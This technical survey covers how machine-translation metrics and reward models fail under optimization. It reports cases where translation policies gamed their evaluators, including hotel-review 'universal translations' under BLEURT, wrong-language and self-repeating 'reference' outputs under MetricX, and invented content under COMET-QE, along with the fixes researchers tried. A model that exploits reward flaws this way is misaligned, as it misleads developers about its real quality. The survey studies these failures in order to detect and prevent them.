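WMT runs challenge sets as a contest in three rounds. In the breaking round, outside teams called Breakers submit examples they expect evaluators to get wrong. In the scoring round, the organisers send out those examples with the ordinary test data, and the evaluators' developers, called Builders, return scores for everything. In the analysis round, the Breakers get the scores for their examples and write up the results. In 2026, WMT invited examples for three tasks: marking errors, predicting scores, and a new task of identifying translations with no errors.

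The 2025 round produced four sets, which Lavie and colleagues summarize. One of them, CoDrift, has 3,326 items in three language pairs and tests a subtler form of the failure that DEMETR found in COMET-QE. Each translation begins faithfully and then drifts into fluent text that has no basis in the source. The builders used a language model to write these continuations, varying their length and how close they stayed to the topic. Developers have used both CometKiwi and MetricX as rewards, but these metrics often gave such translations high scores, so a policy trained on either one could learn to add unsupported material.

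GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias. It has 289,443 source texts that mention an occupation without specifying the person's gender, each with a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. An unbiased evaluator would score the two almost equally. All ten evaluators in the analysis showed statistically significant differences. The average normalized gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for the Polycand metrics. Most evaluators favoured masculine translations overall, but often favoured feminine ones for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. A policy trained on such an evaluator could learn the same stereotype.

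Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested metrics on very bad translations and unusual cases. To get the bad translations, they saved copies of a Japanese–Chinese translation model from early in its training, when it still produced repetitive nonsense. The metric UvA-MT scored the worst of these copies about as highly as the strong systems competing at WMT. This may be because UvA-MT's score is the average likelihood that a language model assigns to the words of a translation, and repetitive text is easy to predict. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some difficulty ranking the worst copies. Knowles and colleagues warn that this could affect systems trained on such metrics, especially early in training.

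They also tested empty outputs and empty sources. When the system returned nothing for a real source text, MetricX-25 scored the empty output around the middle of its range. When the source was empty and the system invented a full passage, UvA-MT and Polycand-2 scored some of the invented passages near the middle of the range they gave to competing systems.

To test how evaluators handle mixed-language output, Knowles and colleagues took 18 Japanese segments that called for a Chinese translation and compared an entirely English version with one that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT each preferred the English version in 17 cases and MetricX-25 in 16, while a prompted judge called mr7.2.1 preferred the mixed version every time. This is only a warning sign, because there were so few segments and there is no settled view on how to score mixed text. It is consistent with what happened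 when Liu and colleagues trained on an earlier MetricX.

### Catastrophic translations

Real systems sometimes produce extreme cases. In the 2025 WMT data, some systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, wrote Serbian in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. These systems reached the human evaluation because the automatic metrics used to select entrants had not flagged any major problem.

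Lavie and colleagues used this accident to test how well evaluators detect catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. For each evaluator and language, they chose the score threshold that separated catastrophic translations from the rest with the highest F1. Because they used the human scores to choose the threshold, the results are the best each evaluator could do.

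| Evaluator | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 86% | 78% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 84% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% | 77% |
| CometKiwi | 55% | 58% | 84% |
| MetricX-25 | 49% | 37% | 77% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 29% | 25% | 76% |
| chrF | 17% | 36% | 80% |
| Sentinel-src (sees only the source) | 8% | 18% | 76% |

The Arabic column looks reassuring until one works out what an evaluator would score by flagging everything. If a share *p* of the translations is catastrophic, flagging all of them gives

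$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With *p* at 61%, flagging everything scores 76%, the same as the sentinel that never saw a translation. GEMBA-v2 was therefore no better than flagging everything at finding catastrophic translations in Arabic, and Claude 4 was barely better. In Serbian, flagging everything scores at most about 7%, because only around 4% of the translations were catastrophic. Claude 4 scored 73% there, far above that baseline.

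An evaluator can rank whole systems well and still miss the failures that matter most. GEMBA-v2, a judge that runs on GPT-4.1 mini, had an average system-level soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.811, second among the teams' main entries. CometKiwi scored 0.526 but was better than GEMBA-v2 at finding disastrous translations in all three languages.

The test suits an evaluator that will filter data, but it gives less direct evidence about one that will serve as a reward. An evaluator might score every Latin-script translation below the Cyrillic translation of the same sentence even though no single threshold separates the two groups. To test for this pairwise difference, a developer would convert good Cyrillic translations to Latin script and compare the two scores in each pair.

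### Unfamiliar domains and languages

Evaluators also have to score texts unlike their training data, most of which comes from past WMT rounds. Agreement is hard to compare across domains because the raters and the systems often change along with the subject. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) kept both fixed. For each of three language pairs, the same annotators marked errors in the output of the same six systems, on news and on two technical domains new to the metrics. The full dataset contains 18,800 annotations.

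Most of the metrics' apparent robustness, with segment-level agreement of up to 0.69, disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for differences between annotators. On chemical texts, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, while people agreed with each other at 0.96. If people agree more in a new domain but a metric's agreement stays the same, the metric is doing worse relative to people. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend reporting human agreement for each domain alongside the metric's.

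Learned evaluators can also be unreliable on unfamiliar languages. Another of the 2025 challenge sets, SSA-MTE, has 12,768 human ratings of translations in 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most evaluators' rank correlation with these ratings was below 0.4, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was about 0.1. MetricX-25 did only about as well as chrF.

In literary translation, automatic metrics can favor the versions that readers like less. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a pipeline of AI agents. Two readers judged each of 386 pairs of passages, and 522 of the 772 judgments favored the human version. MetricX, CometKiwi and LiTransProQA (an LLM judge designed for literature) all gave the machine versions better average scores. Their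 rank correlations with the readers' preferences ranged from −0.075 for MetricX to −0.318 for CometKiwi.

Taste accounts for some of the disagreement, since two readers chose the same version of a passage only 64% of the time. But random differences in taste would pull a correlation towards zero, not below it. LiTransProQA's result has a further explanation, because the agents had revised their translations until they passed a review based on a modified version of that metric. Its near-perfect average of 0.996 for the machine versions is therefore not surprising. The review did not use the other two metrics.

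It is also unclear how much the literary domain contributed to the failure. Freitag and colleagues had already found that metrics failed to rank human translations above machine ones in ordinary news. Comparing several machine translations of the same novels would help separate the effect of the domain from the metrics' difficulty with human translations.

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) studies translations of famous lines from five Soviet comedies. In one, a kindergarten director playing the wolf introduces himself with a rhyming threat. Language models usually translated it accurately but without the rhyme, which loses the joke. Metrics that used no reference translation did not track human judgments of such lines, even when they scored the lines alone. An LLM judge tracked those judgments when it had an approved translation and a short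 explanation of what made each line difficult. Giving the evaluator better information can therefore repair some failures in a new domain, though people had to check that information first.

### Reward models

Tests of reward models for assistants use the same two kinds of edit. The score should fall when an edit damages the answer and stay about the same when an edit changes only the style.

RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines subtle errors with differences in style. One model writes both a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, each in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The hardest comparisons set a plain correct answer against a longer, better-formatted wrong one. When style favoured the wrong answer, leading reward models averaged 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A policy could raise its score from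 such a model by adding length and formatting instead of correcting mistakes.

reWordBench, by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2025), takes comparisons from an existing benchmark and rewrites them in ways that should not change which answer is better. Small changes were sometimes enough to push leading reward models well below chance. A high score on the original benchmark had partly reflected its particular wording.

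*Reward Auditor* (2025) extends this approach by adding the kind of noise found in real prompts, such as stray spaces around punctuation or a random username after the instruction. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) extends it to process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. It pairs thousands of mathematical solutions with altered versions. In one test, the researchers kept the solution but changed the question. The reward from Skywork's model typically fell by about 0.8, but the reward from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B stayed high. The Qwen model's reward evidently depended on whether the reasoning looked sound, not on whether it answered the question, much as COMET-QE accepted fluent translations of the wrong sentence.

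*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the reward model's gradients, rather than fixed edits, to guide paraphrasing for up to 15 rounds, until the preference flips. It tests only pairs that the model first judged correctly, so every flip is from right to wrong. Noisy scores on close pairs would also produce some flips. Counting how often similar rewriting corrects a wrong preference would show how much of the effect is noise.

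### What a pass is worth

A challenge set can reveal specific faults with few examples. MSLC25 revealed several failures with only 369 items, and a developer can see from a failed item what to fix. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. An evaluator that gets all 1,000 examples of an error right could still get up to 0.3% of such cases wrong, at 95% confidence, and optimization favours the cases it gets wrong. That bound also applies only if the examples resemble what the policy will write, and they may not. DEMETR's sentences, for example, are all in English, 15 to 25 words long, and mostly news or informational text.

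The labels can also be wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that SPAN-ACES, a version of ACES for locating errors, marks only the error its builders inserted. An evaluator that correctly finds another error in the same translation loses points for a false alarm.

The more basic limit is that people can insert only the errors they have thought of. Finding others may require a search that optimizes against the evaluator.

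Developers can also train on the tests. BLEURT's developers trained it partly on artificially corrupted sentences, and DEMETR and ACES are both public. This can be a legitimate way to improve an evaluator. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult part of the benchmark. Policies optimized against these models also wrote better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons with policies optimized against an ordinary reward model. But once an evaluator has trained on changed numbers, its score on changed numbers is little evidence of how well it detects errors it has not seen. To test whether the training generalizes, a developer has to hold back whole types of error, because an evaluator trained on some examples of a type has already learned that type.

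## Optimizing against an evaluator to expose its errors

A developer can look for errors that no challenge set covers by deliberately optimizing against the evaluator and reading the highest-scoring outputs. This can mean using the evaluator to choose among samples from an unchanged policy, or training a policy on the evaluator's score. Translation researchers have done both, some to get better translations and others to study their metrics.

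### Choosing by consensus or by score

Translation systems usually choose their output by beam search, which builds several translations word by word, drops the less probable ones along the way, and returns the most probable one it finds. MBR decoding looks for the translation that most resembles the system's other likely translations. It takes four steps:

1. The policy samples *n* translations of the source text.
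2. A reference-based metric scores each sample against every sample in the pool, treating the latter as if it were a human reference.
3. The program averages each sample's scores.
4. The program returns the sample with the highest average.

If *u* is the metric, *x* the source text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the samples, the chosen translation is

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y_i}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(x, y_i, y_j)$$

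Ideally, the average would cover all the translations people might write. The method uses samples from the policy instead, so it depends on the policy translating reasonably well.

Suppose a policy samples three translations of the German sentence "Der Laden öffnet um neun", and a metric gives them these invented scores.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
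| A: "The shop opens at nine." | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B: "The store opens at nine." | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| C: "The shop sells fresh flowers." | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A wins, and C comes last because neither of the others resembles it. QE reranking, which is best-of-*n* with a QE metric, would score each candidate against the German source without comparing the candidates with each other. If the QE metric overrated C, C would win.

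MBR decoding gives less protection against small errors. Suppose C is instead "The shop opens at ten", and the metric is barely sensitive to the number, so that C scores 0.95 against A and 0.93 against B. The averages become 0.950 for A, 0.943 for B and 0.960 for C. C wins with the wrong opening time, although the other two candidates have it right.

### A metric that held up

The best case for optimizing a learned metric in this way comes from Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in a news test set and ran MBR decoding with five metrics. Professional translators then marked errors in the winning translations under MQM, where a lower penalty is better. For English–German, the average penalty was 2.03 for beam search and 0.39 for a human translation. The table shows the results for each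 metric, with the metrics' own scores computed against a human reference.

| Metric used for MBR | Its own score, beam search → MBR | MQM penalty after MBR |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (computed per sentence) | 34.2 → 34.8 | 1.86 |
| chrF | 62.5 → 64.1 | 2.14 |
| YiSi | 85.3 → 86.0 | 2.45 |
| BLEURT, older version | 26.8 → 50.0 | 1.57 |
| BLEURT, newer version | 71.6 → 79.0 | 1.66 |

Every metric scored the translations it selected higher than the beam search output, but raters judged only those selected by the two BLEURT versions to be significantly better. With the newer version, raters found 98 major cases of inappropriate terminology, down from 151, and 58 major mistranslations, down from 70. The BLEU score of these translations fell from 34.3 to 25.4 because BLEURT selected less common wording, so a drop in a second metric does not prove that optimization has gone wrong. The improvement was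 small for German–English, where beam search already had a penalty of only 0.35.

The result depended heavily on the translation model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a model of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, and had professionals rate the output from 0 to 6. MBR with BLEURT raised the larger model's rating from 4.47 to 4.67. It lowered the smaller model's rating from 4.31 to 3.55, even though the BLEURT score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5. The smaller model's samples were worse both as candidates and as substitutes for reference translations.

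QE reranking did badly even with the larger model's samples. The group tried the QE metrics that had done best in WMT's two most recent tests, the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE. The translations they ranked highest received ratings of 4.05 and 3.44, well below the 4.47 for beam search. Some of these translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source, a weakness that the DEMETR challenge set later measured directly in COMET-QE. MBR decoding had the same bad samples in its pool but rejected them because they were unlike the rest. That helps a developer who wants good translations, but QE reranking better reveals whether an evaluator overrates unrelated text.

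### Biases that decoding brought out

If the pool of samples stays the same and only the metric changes, any consistent difference between the selected samples comes from the metric. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) uses this to study length. The metric chrF can be weighted towards precision (how much of the output also occurs in the reference) or recall (how much of the reference also occurs in the output). In German–French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and random samples from the policy averaged 20.0. MBR decoding chose translations averaging 18.0 tokens with a precision-heavy chrF and 20.9 with a recall-heavy one. Averaging the scores in both directions was meant to remove the preference, but the translations were still too short.

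Some biases come from the procedure, however. MBR output overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. Random samples had roughly the right frequencies. A rare word appears in few samples, so a translation that contains it matches few of the others. All the metrics in this study compared surface wording, which would make the effect stronger.

Müller and Sennrich also added untranslated sentences to the training data. When these made up about 10% of the training examples, beam search copied the source in around half of its outputs, while MBR decoding did so in under 10%. MBR decoding also reduced hallucinations, meaning fluent text unrelated to the source. So a metric that gives high scores to copied or hallucinated text could still pass a test based on MBR decoding, as long as such outputs are a minority in the candidate pool and differ from the rest.

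Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proposed the method specifically to find metrics' flaws. They sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in both directions between German and English, then read COMET's choices alongside those of chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. In one of COMET's choices, a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. In another, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". COMET chose several such translations even though most of the samples had the right number or name.

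They then counted these errors with a program and checked the mismatched numbers by hand. The share of numbers confirmed to be wrong was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version tuned on MQM ratings. For names, the program measured overlap with a human reference. In English–German, a second human translation scored 77.7%, beam search 70.0%, MBR with chrF++ 62.4%, and MBR with the 2020 COMET 54.2%.

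The fault might have been in the setting, since COMET's developers had trained it to compare translations with human references, not with a policy's samples. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich made one small change at a time to a human translation, such as altering a digit in a number, a letter in a name, or a letter in an ordinary noun. With the samples as references, the COMET score fell by an average of 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. They repeated the test on beam search output with two human references in place of the samples, and the drops grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360. Better references therefore made COMET more sensitive, but a misspelled noun still lowered the score about five times as much as a wrong number.

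In an easier test of numbers, at WMT 2021, COMET had mostly scored a correct human translation higher than the same translation with swapped numbers. But as the small margins on DEMETR also suggest, its penalty for a wrong number was often too small to determine which sample scored highest when the samples differed in other ways too.

Adding examples of the error to the training data helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with corrupted numbers and names to the 640,000 rated translations that COMET learned from, and lowered their scores by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, 0.8 standard deviations, the retrained COMET chose fewer wrong numbers and names. It still did worse than chrF++ or BLEU in six of eight comparisons (numbers and names, in two translation directions, against each metric). Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language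 model inside COMET represents different numbers so similarly that later training can hardly separate them.

The retrained versions' system-level correlation with human ratings stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average. An ordinary agreement test would not have revealed either the flaw or the partial repair. The study covers one family of metrics and one language pair, and provides little evidence about whether current evaluators have trouble with numbers.

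### Training on earlier metrics

Decoding can return only what the policy has already sampled, whereas training can make a rare output common, so that the policy samples variations on it and may find one that scores even higher. The two best-known experiments of this kind used metrics and translation models that are now several years old, so they are more useful as examples of the kinds of failure that can occur than as evidence about any current evaluator.

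Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained models in six language directions using minimum risk training. For each source sentence *x* with reference *y*, the model proposes a set *Y*(*x*) of candidates, here 12, and training lowers the expected loss

$$\sum_{\hat{y} \in Y(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where *P* is the model's probability for a candidate and Δ is its loss according to the metric. Probability moves toward candidates that the metric scores well. The group trained one model on each metric and watched the other metrics for signs of trouble.

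When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German translation model to maximize BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but the other metrics collapsed, with BLEU falling to zero. The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a slightly garbled German passage about a hotel with a good location and helpful staff. The researchers call such a passage a universal translation. BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The model produced this passage for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version with one letter capitalized differently for another 386.

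They traced the subject matter to the training data, which contained many near-identical hotel reviews. The policy could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT did not penalize them. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a cruder flaw. Training to maximize it in German–English translation produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!" A different setting produced universal suffixes, which the model could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

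MBR decoding with BLEURT had improved human ratings in the same direction, English–German. The two experiments used different translation models, so the comparison is loose, but the results probably differed because an unoptimized policy would almost never sample a hotel review as the translation of a news sentence, even in 1,000 attempts. If one had appeared among the candidates, MBR decoding might well have chosen it.

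Two changes prevented the collapse. One mixed the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards reproducing the reference word by word. The other averaged BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. After training on either average, the model no longer gave different sentences the same translation. Training on COMET alone had not caused a collapse. Yan and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such a result, because all the metrics they used for monitoring could share an unnoticed defect.

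*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a translation model on outputs chosen by a quality estimation (QE) metric. Each cycle sampled eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences, kept the one the metric scored highest, and trained the model on those. After 10 or 20 cycles with a 2021 version of COMET-QE as the metric, the reward had risen while quality, as measured by BLEURT, had fallen in three of four settings.

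The metric's scores for a Chinese phrase show how this could happen. A correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. The same translation in German scored 4.58, and a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. Length and language errors were uncommon early in training and surged late, so a developer who checked halfway through might have seen nothing wrong.

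The group repaired the method by rejecting any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. In the worst case, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for Ukrainian, Czech and English, training without this rule lowered the BLEURT score from 59.4 to 41.4, while training with it raised the score to 65.9. Professional translators also compared a different policy, trained with the repaired method, with its starting model on Chinese and English. They judged the trained policy's translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. However, this language pair has plentiful data, and training without the rule had also helped there. He and colleagues note that the rule cannot catch an invented sentence of plausible length, and that language-identification programs are unreliable for the rarest languages.

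### Training on MetricX

The MetricX run that ended with 92% of outputs in the wrong language shows that a much stronger metric had some of the same flaws. Liu and colleagues used 254,000 training sentences covering 1,016 language directions. They describe five types of bad output that MetricX scored too highly:

- **Untranslated text.** Models learned to repeat or paraphrase the source. MetricX could give a perfect score to an exact copy. In one English–Chinese example, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, far better than the −3.70 for a Chinese translation with invented details.
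- **The wrong language.** A Portuguese translation scored −1.85 where the task called for Spanish, while a Spanish one with an added sentence about antibiotics scored −3.11.
- **Added content**, as in that Spanish translation.
- **Missing content.**
- **A self-made reference.** The model wrote a translation, then a line introducing a Chinese translation, then the same translation again. MetricX can work with or without a reference and receives all its text as one sequence, so it apparently took the repetition for a matching reference.

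The last trick is hard to anticipate, so a challenge set would probably not have included it. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to use it in every output, while the larger models never did.

The training algorithm can also magnify small differences in score. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of −0.29, −0.35 and −0.37 produce exactly the same training signal as −2.9, −3.5 and −3.7. If MetricX consistently gives slightly higher scores to outputs in the wrong language when all the scores are near perfect, training pushes toward that language as hard as it would if the difference were large.

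The group's repaired reward adds a language check and a word-alignment score:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,A(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A translation into the wrong language therefore gets the lowest score on MetricX's scale. To compute the alignment *A*, a program represents each token of the source and the translation as a list of numbers and pairs the tokens whose meanings match closely in both directions. If the source has *m* tokens, the translation *n*, and the program finds *a* pairs, the score simplifies to

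$$A = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Suppose a source and its translation have 20 tokens each, with 16 pairs. *A* is 0.80, which adds 16 points to the reward. If the policy adds ten invented tokens to the translation, *A* falls to 0.64 and the bonus to 12.8. That loss of 3.2 points is large compared with most of the gaps in MetricX scores above. Leaving part of the source untranslated also lowers *A*, because there are fewer pairs.

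A policy could also exploit the alignment score by mixing the two languages, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself perfectly. An ordinary language detector often missed such mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added a second program that finds passages in another language and masks them before the alignment step. The *y*′ in the formula is the masked translation.

The parts of the reward were tested by training LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca with and without them. In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works on word fragments. The last two columns are averages for translation into seven languages. In the xCOMET column, any translation in the wrong language gets the minimum score.

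| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The language check alone fixed the most obvious failure and produced the model that scored best on xCOMET. But its translations were still much too long (human references averaged 62.0 tokens), and its spBLEU was about five points lower than before training. If the group had relied on xCOMET, they would have seen no reason to add the alignment score.

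The choice of 20 as the weight also depends on which metric one trusts. As the group raised the weight from 0 to 20 on a validation set, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX fell from −4.38 to −5.27 and xCOMET from 73.6 to 72.5. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. The group chose 20 because spBLEU uses no learned evaluator and seemed harder to exploit. This is reasonable, but spBLEU and word alignment both tend to favour literal translation, so they may agree because of that shared bias rather than because the translations are better.

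Human ratings are a better check. Native speakers compared translations from the starting model and the fully trained one in random order. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases, found the two equal in 34%, and preferred the starting model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. The average score given by Gemini 3 Flash, used as an LLM judge with human references, rose from 57.3 to 67.0 across more than 1,400 language directions. These results are good evidence that the full reward improved translation overall, but they do not isolate the contribution of word alignment, because the raters did not compare the full reward with the language check alone.

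### What decoding and training find, and at what cost

Decoding is the easier test to interpret. The rejected candidates are still available, so a developer can compare the winner with a better candidate from the same pool and see what the evaluator scored higher. No learning rate or other training setting complicates the comparison. The test also detects subtle errors that a policy makes fairly often, such as wrong numbers. But it can only find errors that the policy already makes, and MBR decoding narrows the range further by rejecting unusual samples.

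Training led to outputs that the starting policies would rarely or never have produced, including the hotel review and the self-made reference. It also shows how errors accumulate. The evaluator preferred the wrong language by only a fraction of a point, which looks harmless in a single comparison, but this was enough to shift nearly all of one policy's output into that language.

Decoding with an evaluator can require more scores than training against it, which narrows the difference in computation. For *n* samples per sentence, QE reranking needs *n* scores and MBR decoding needs *n*². With 1,000 samples, MBR decoding needs a million scores per sentence, or about a billion for the English–German test set of 1,002 sentences. In the experiments by He and colleagues, ten rounds of training needed only about 82,000 scores, though they also required updating a model with billions of parameters.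 Yan and colleagues reached the highest BLEURT score after 5,750 training steps, compared with 163,000 to train the original English–German model, so a training run used only to test the evaluator can be short.

Several methods reduce the computation MBR decoding needs. Freitag and colleagues found that comparing 1,000 candidates with only five randomly chosen samples kept much of the gain in BLEURT score. Amrhein and Sennrich's program has COMET process each text once and reuses the result in every comparison. Swapping two translations should change only the sign of PEAR's prediction, so Proietti and colleagues could halve the comparisons among 100 candidates with almost no change in the results. They judged those results only with other metrics, so it remains unclear whether people would prefer PEAR's choices.

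Selecting outputs and then training on them once is an intermediate option. When Liu and colleagues trained on the best of 32 translations under the repaired reward, average spBLEU rose from 17.3 to 18.8, compared with 19.5 for full reinforcement learning. One round of selection and training therefore achieved about 70% of the gain, and presumably gave the policy less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the reward.

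### How to read a failure or a clean result

A bad optimized output can result from the training or decoding rather than the evaluator. He and colleagues also tried minimum risk training and found it hard to keep stable, and an unstable run can ruin a policy under any reward. MBR decoding can fail because the samples make poor references. To check whether the evaluator is at fault, the developer can score the bad output directly against a good one for the same source, as in the whisky example. If the bad output scores higher, the evaluator has a flaw; otherwise, the developer should look for the problem in the training or decoding.

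If optimizing a policy against an evaluator exposes no errors, that result applies only to the policy tested. In the Ukrainian and Czech experiments, the same unrepaired COMET-QE reward raised the BLEURT score of a LLaMA-2 model by 11 points and lowered that of the smaller translation model by 18. A developer who had tested only on LLaMA-2 would have approved the reward. The result can also depend on the language pair. Yan and colleagues found that training on BLEURT caused collapse in English–German and English–Chinese, but not in the three directions into English that they tried.

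A clean result also applies only up to the amount of optimization in the test. Errors under COMET-QE surged late, so ten clean rounds are weak evidence about the twentieth. A test run should therefore optimize harder than the intended training, with more samples, more steps or a weaker KL penalty.

Finally, optimization exposes an evaluator's errors only if someone notices them. Any reader can spot a universal translation, and repeated outputs are easy to count, but a wrong year in a fluent sentence is visible only to someone who checks the source. Other metrics can cover far more text than a human reader, but they may miss the same errors. In the run where BLEURT fell by 18 points, COMET rose by 2.4, probably because COMET and the COMET-QE reward were closely related and both overrated translations in the wrong language.

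## Measuring progress after the evaluator has been optimized

After training, a developer cannot tell from the evaluator's own score whether the policy has improved, because the score also rises when the policy only exploits the evaluator's errors. Developers usually measure progress with a different metric instead, but that metric can share the evaluator's errors, as COMET shared those of COMET-QE.

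*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to measure it. Interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric affects the policy's weights through the training data or the reward.

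How far a second metric helps depends on whether its errors are independent of those of the optimized metric. In the earlier model with normally distributed errors of variance *s*², quality accounts for 1/(1 + *s*²) of any gain in the score. Let *U*₁ be the score from the optimized metric, *U*₂ the score from the one used for monitoring, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

$$ \mathbb{E}[U_2 \mid U_1 = u] = \frac{1+\rho s^2}{1+s^2}\,u$$

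Suppose *s*² is 1 and selection raises the optimized score by 2 points. True quality then rises by 1 point and the monitoring score by 1 + ρ points. The monitoring score therefore matches the true gain if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but overstates it by 50% if ρ is 0.5.

A developer can't infer ρ from how well each metric agrees with people, because both metrics in this example correlate with quality at 0.71 whatever ρ is. To estimate ρ, a developer needs to collect human ratings of the same outputs, subtract them from each metric's scores, and correlate the remainders. Each rating should be an average across several people, because a single rater's mistakes would appear in both remainders and make the metrics look more alike than they are.

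Learned translation metrics can make the same errors because most are fitted to the same WMT ratings and several start from the same pretrained model. Among the entries that Lavie and colleagues list for 2025, COMET-22, rankedCOMET and the Polycand metrics all use XLM-RoBERTa. Using a different architecture does not remove a bias that comes from the raters, because every metric fitted to their ratings can learn it.

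### What raters found after decoding

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether translations selected with one metric can be fairly scored with another. They sampled 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with 17 metrics, using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding for the 12 that need a reference and reranking for the five quality estimation (QE) metrics. They then scored the selected translations with many of the same metrics. They compared these translations with the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step without using a metric.

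The human standard was professional-style MQM annotation for six language pairs. The group chose 400 source segments per pair, and for each segment, one rater marked the errors in all the competing translations. The table compares the raters' average penalties with the metrics' scores, which are averages over 14 language pairs. Lower is better in the first two columns of figures.

| Method | Raters' penalty | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
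|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.66 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 50.7 |
| Ensemble of varied metrics | 1.27 | 1.09 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 57.4 |

This version of MetricX predicts a penalty on the MQM scale, so its predictions can be compared directly with the raters' penalties. After MBR decoding with MetricX, the predicted penalty fell by 58%, but the raters' penalty rose slightly. Scores from xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL, which were not used in the selection, also clearly improved. Raters judged the reranked translations significantly worse than greedy output, while MetricX, xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL all scored them significantly better. A developer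 who had used any of those three metrics as an independent check would have adopted a method that made translations worse.

Neither COMET-22 nor chrF would have been a safe monitor, although both fell after each method. chrF dropped by about seven points after MBR with MetricX, even though raters saw hardly any difference, and COMET-22 has shown misleading gains in other experiments.

For example, in a test sentence from a Chinese customer's story, a seller says that an order has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this adequately. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose a fluent version in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater gave that version 10 penalty points for accuracy. MetricX predicted a penalty of 0.26 for it, compared with 0.66 for the greedy translation, and xCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score. CometKiwi-XXL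 and COMET-22 scored it lower than the greedy translation.

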